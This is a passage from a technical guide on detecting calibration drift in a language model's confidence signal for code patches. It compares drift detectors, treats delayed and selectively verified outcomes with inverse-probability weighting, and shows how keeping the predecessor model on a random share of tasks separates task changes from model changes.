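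ADWIN, an established detector, did better on this benchmark, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. However, its guarantee applies to each comparison rather than the whole stream, so false alarms can accumulate over longer periods. The Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues identify as a form of CUSUM, raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams. Farran had left it at its default settings, so this result is stronger evidence against untuned control limits than against CUSUM methods.

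PITMonitor becomes less sensitive after a long stable period. The histogram adapts slowly, and new observations gradually make later ones look normal. The way the stake is divided also makes early changes easier to detect. A bet that starts at the first observation must grow 40-fold to raise an alarm by itself, while one that starts at observation 2,500 must grow about 125 million-fold. If each observation increased the winnings by 10%, the first bet would need 39 observations and the second 196. Farran suggests resetting the histogram periodically.

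The team should not reset PITMonitor at a release, because it detects changes in calibration, not poor calibration. If it started with the candidate's first attempt, the candidate's errors would become part of its baseline, and it could miss a signal that had been wrong since the update. The team should start it on the predecessor's attempts and keep it running through the release. Improvements in calibration can also trigger alarms, so the team should examine the values of $U$ to find out which way the relation moved.

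The method also needs to be adapted for pass-or-fail outcomes. A standard adaptation is to draw $U$ at random between 0 and $1-S$ after a failure, and between $1-S$ and 1 after a success. If the signal is calibrated, $U$ is then uniform, as the method requires. Farran's tests did not include pass-or-fail outcomes, so the reported delays may not apply to them.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Both monitors assume that the graded attempts are typical of all attempts with the same signal. This assumption can fail when successes and failures take different lengths of time to confirm. Suppose after an update, 100 patches have a signal of 0.8, but only 60 of them work. A week later, the team has confirmed 54 of the 60 successes but only 20 of the 40 failures. The success rate among the graded patches is 73%, so the signal appears to be 0.07 too high when it is actually 0.20 too high.

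The team can avoid this bias by choosing a waiting period long enough for nearly all outcomes to arrive and analysing each attempt only when it reaches that age. The team should feed attempts to the monitor in the order the model made them, not the order their outcomes arrived. The waiting period adds to the detection delay. If a chart needs 38 outcomes to raise an alarm and the model makes 1,000 attempts a day, the model makes enough attempts in less than an hour. With a one-week wait, it would make about 7,000 more before the alarm.

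### Outcomes that depend on the signal

Many teams verify only promising attempts because full tests take a lot of resources. Suppose a team tests every patch whose signal is 0.8 and discards the rest. After an update, patches at 0.8 still work 80% of the time, but the success rate has risen from 20% to 50% at a signal of 0.2 and from 50% to 70% at 0.5. The tested patches show no drift, but across all attempts the signal is now 0.17 too low on average and the AUROC has fallen from 0.752 to 0.642. The team now discards 430 working patches out of every 1,000 attempts.

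Auditing a random tenth of the patches that the team would otherwise discard reveals the change. The table shows the expected results.

| Signal | Attempts | Successes | Verified | Successes among verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 280 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 300 | 240 |

Averaging over the 370 verified attempts would still mislead, because most of them have a signal of 0.8. The signal would seem to be only 0.05 too low. To correct this, the team can use the same inverse-probability weights as DISCERN. Let $V_i$ be 1 if the team verifies attempt $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it does. The estimated average error is

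$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{V_i}{\pi_i}\,(S_i - Y_i).$$

The estimate is unbiased because $V_i/\pi_i$ has an average of 1 for every attempt. Here the audited patches count ten times each, and the result is

$$\frac{10\,(6-15) + 10\,(20-28) + (240-240)}{1000} = -0.17.$$

The standard error is about 0.04 if the team audits exactly 30 and 40 patches at the two lower signals. That is precise enough to detect this drift, but not to show that a change is smaller than the margin of 0.03 used earlier. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 16 times as many attempts at the same audit rate.

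The probability of verifying an attempt may depend on the signal, but it must be known and above zero for every attempt. As with DISCERN, it must not depend on the outcome, so the team should exclude the results of complaint investigations from the estimate unless the random audit also selected those patches.

A CUSUM chart does not need these weights because it compares each outcome with the signal on the same attempt, and random selection based on the signal does not change the success rate at any given signal value. But the chart can detect drift only at values that the team samples. PITMonitor also needs a stable audit rule. If the signal was already too high at some values and too low at others, a new mix of audited attempts could trigger an alarm even though the success rate at each value had not changed.

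If patches with a high signal skip review, as in the earlier example, the missing outcomes are above the threshold instead of below it. Reviewers grade the rejected patches, but faults in accepted ones may be found only when they cause damage, so the audit should sample accepted patches. At 20 dollars per review, checking 30 of the 300 accepted patches costs 600 dollars per 1,000 attempts. In Case C, accepted failures rise from 60 to 150, and at 100 dollars each the 90 extra failures cost 9,000 dollars.

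### Separating new tasks from a new model

After an alarm following a release, the cause still has to be found. Franck and colleagues recommend asking whether someone changed the model without recalibrating it, whether operating conditions changed, and whether new kinds of object appeared. They advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on. For a language model, a team can partly answer these questions experimentally by keeping the previous model in service and sending it a random share of the tasks.

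Suppose that the predecessor's signal was accurate on average before the release. Over the next month, the team gives the predecessor 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, and these are the average errors:

| Version | Before the release | Month after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Candidate | | +0.11 |

The predecessor did not change, so its new error of 0.08 must come from the tasks or how the team grades them. The update accounts for the remaining 0.03. If the team had not kept some traffic on the predecessor, it would have attributed all 0.11 to the update and might have rolled it back, which would have left most of the error in place.

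The estimate of 0.03 applies to the current tasks. The two versions could have been equally accurate on last month's tasks and differ only on the new ones. The team can check by comparing the versions separately on old and new kinds of task.

Splitting the traffic measures the effect of an update fairly imprecisely. If the errors of both versions have a standard deviation of 0.443, as in the earlier example, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.006 to 0.054, even with all 10,000 outcomes graded. Running both versions on the same 1,000 tasks would give almost the same precision with only 2,000 graded attempts, because the attempts are paired. But users normally see only one of the two patches, so the team must verify the other itself.

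The team has to assign tasks to the candidate and its predecessor at random. If enthusiastic customers try the candidate first and bring harder tasks, the team can't tell whether a difference in outcomes comes from the model or the customers. Related tasks, such as successive requests about the same code, should go to the same version, and the analysis should treat them as a group. The predecessor's setup must stay unchanged, and both versions need the same waiting period and verifier.

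A parallel run can also make signals more useful when outcomes are missing. If the share of patches above the threshold rises for both versions, the tasks have probably changed. If it rises only for the candidate, the update is the likely cause, and the team can direct more of its audit to the candidate. If neither share changes, the candidate could still have drifted as in Case B or Case C, so the team needs to continue the random audit.
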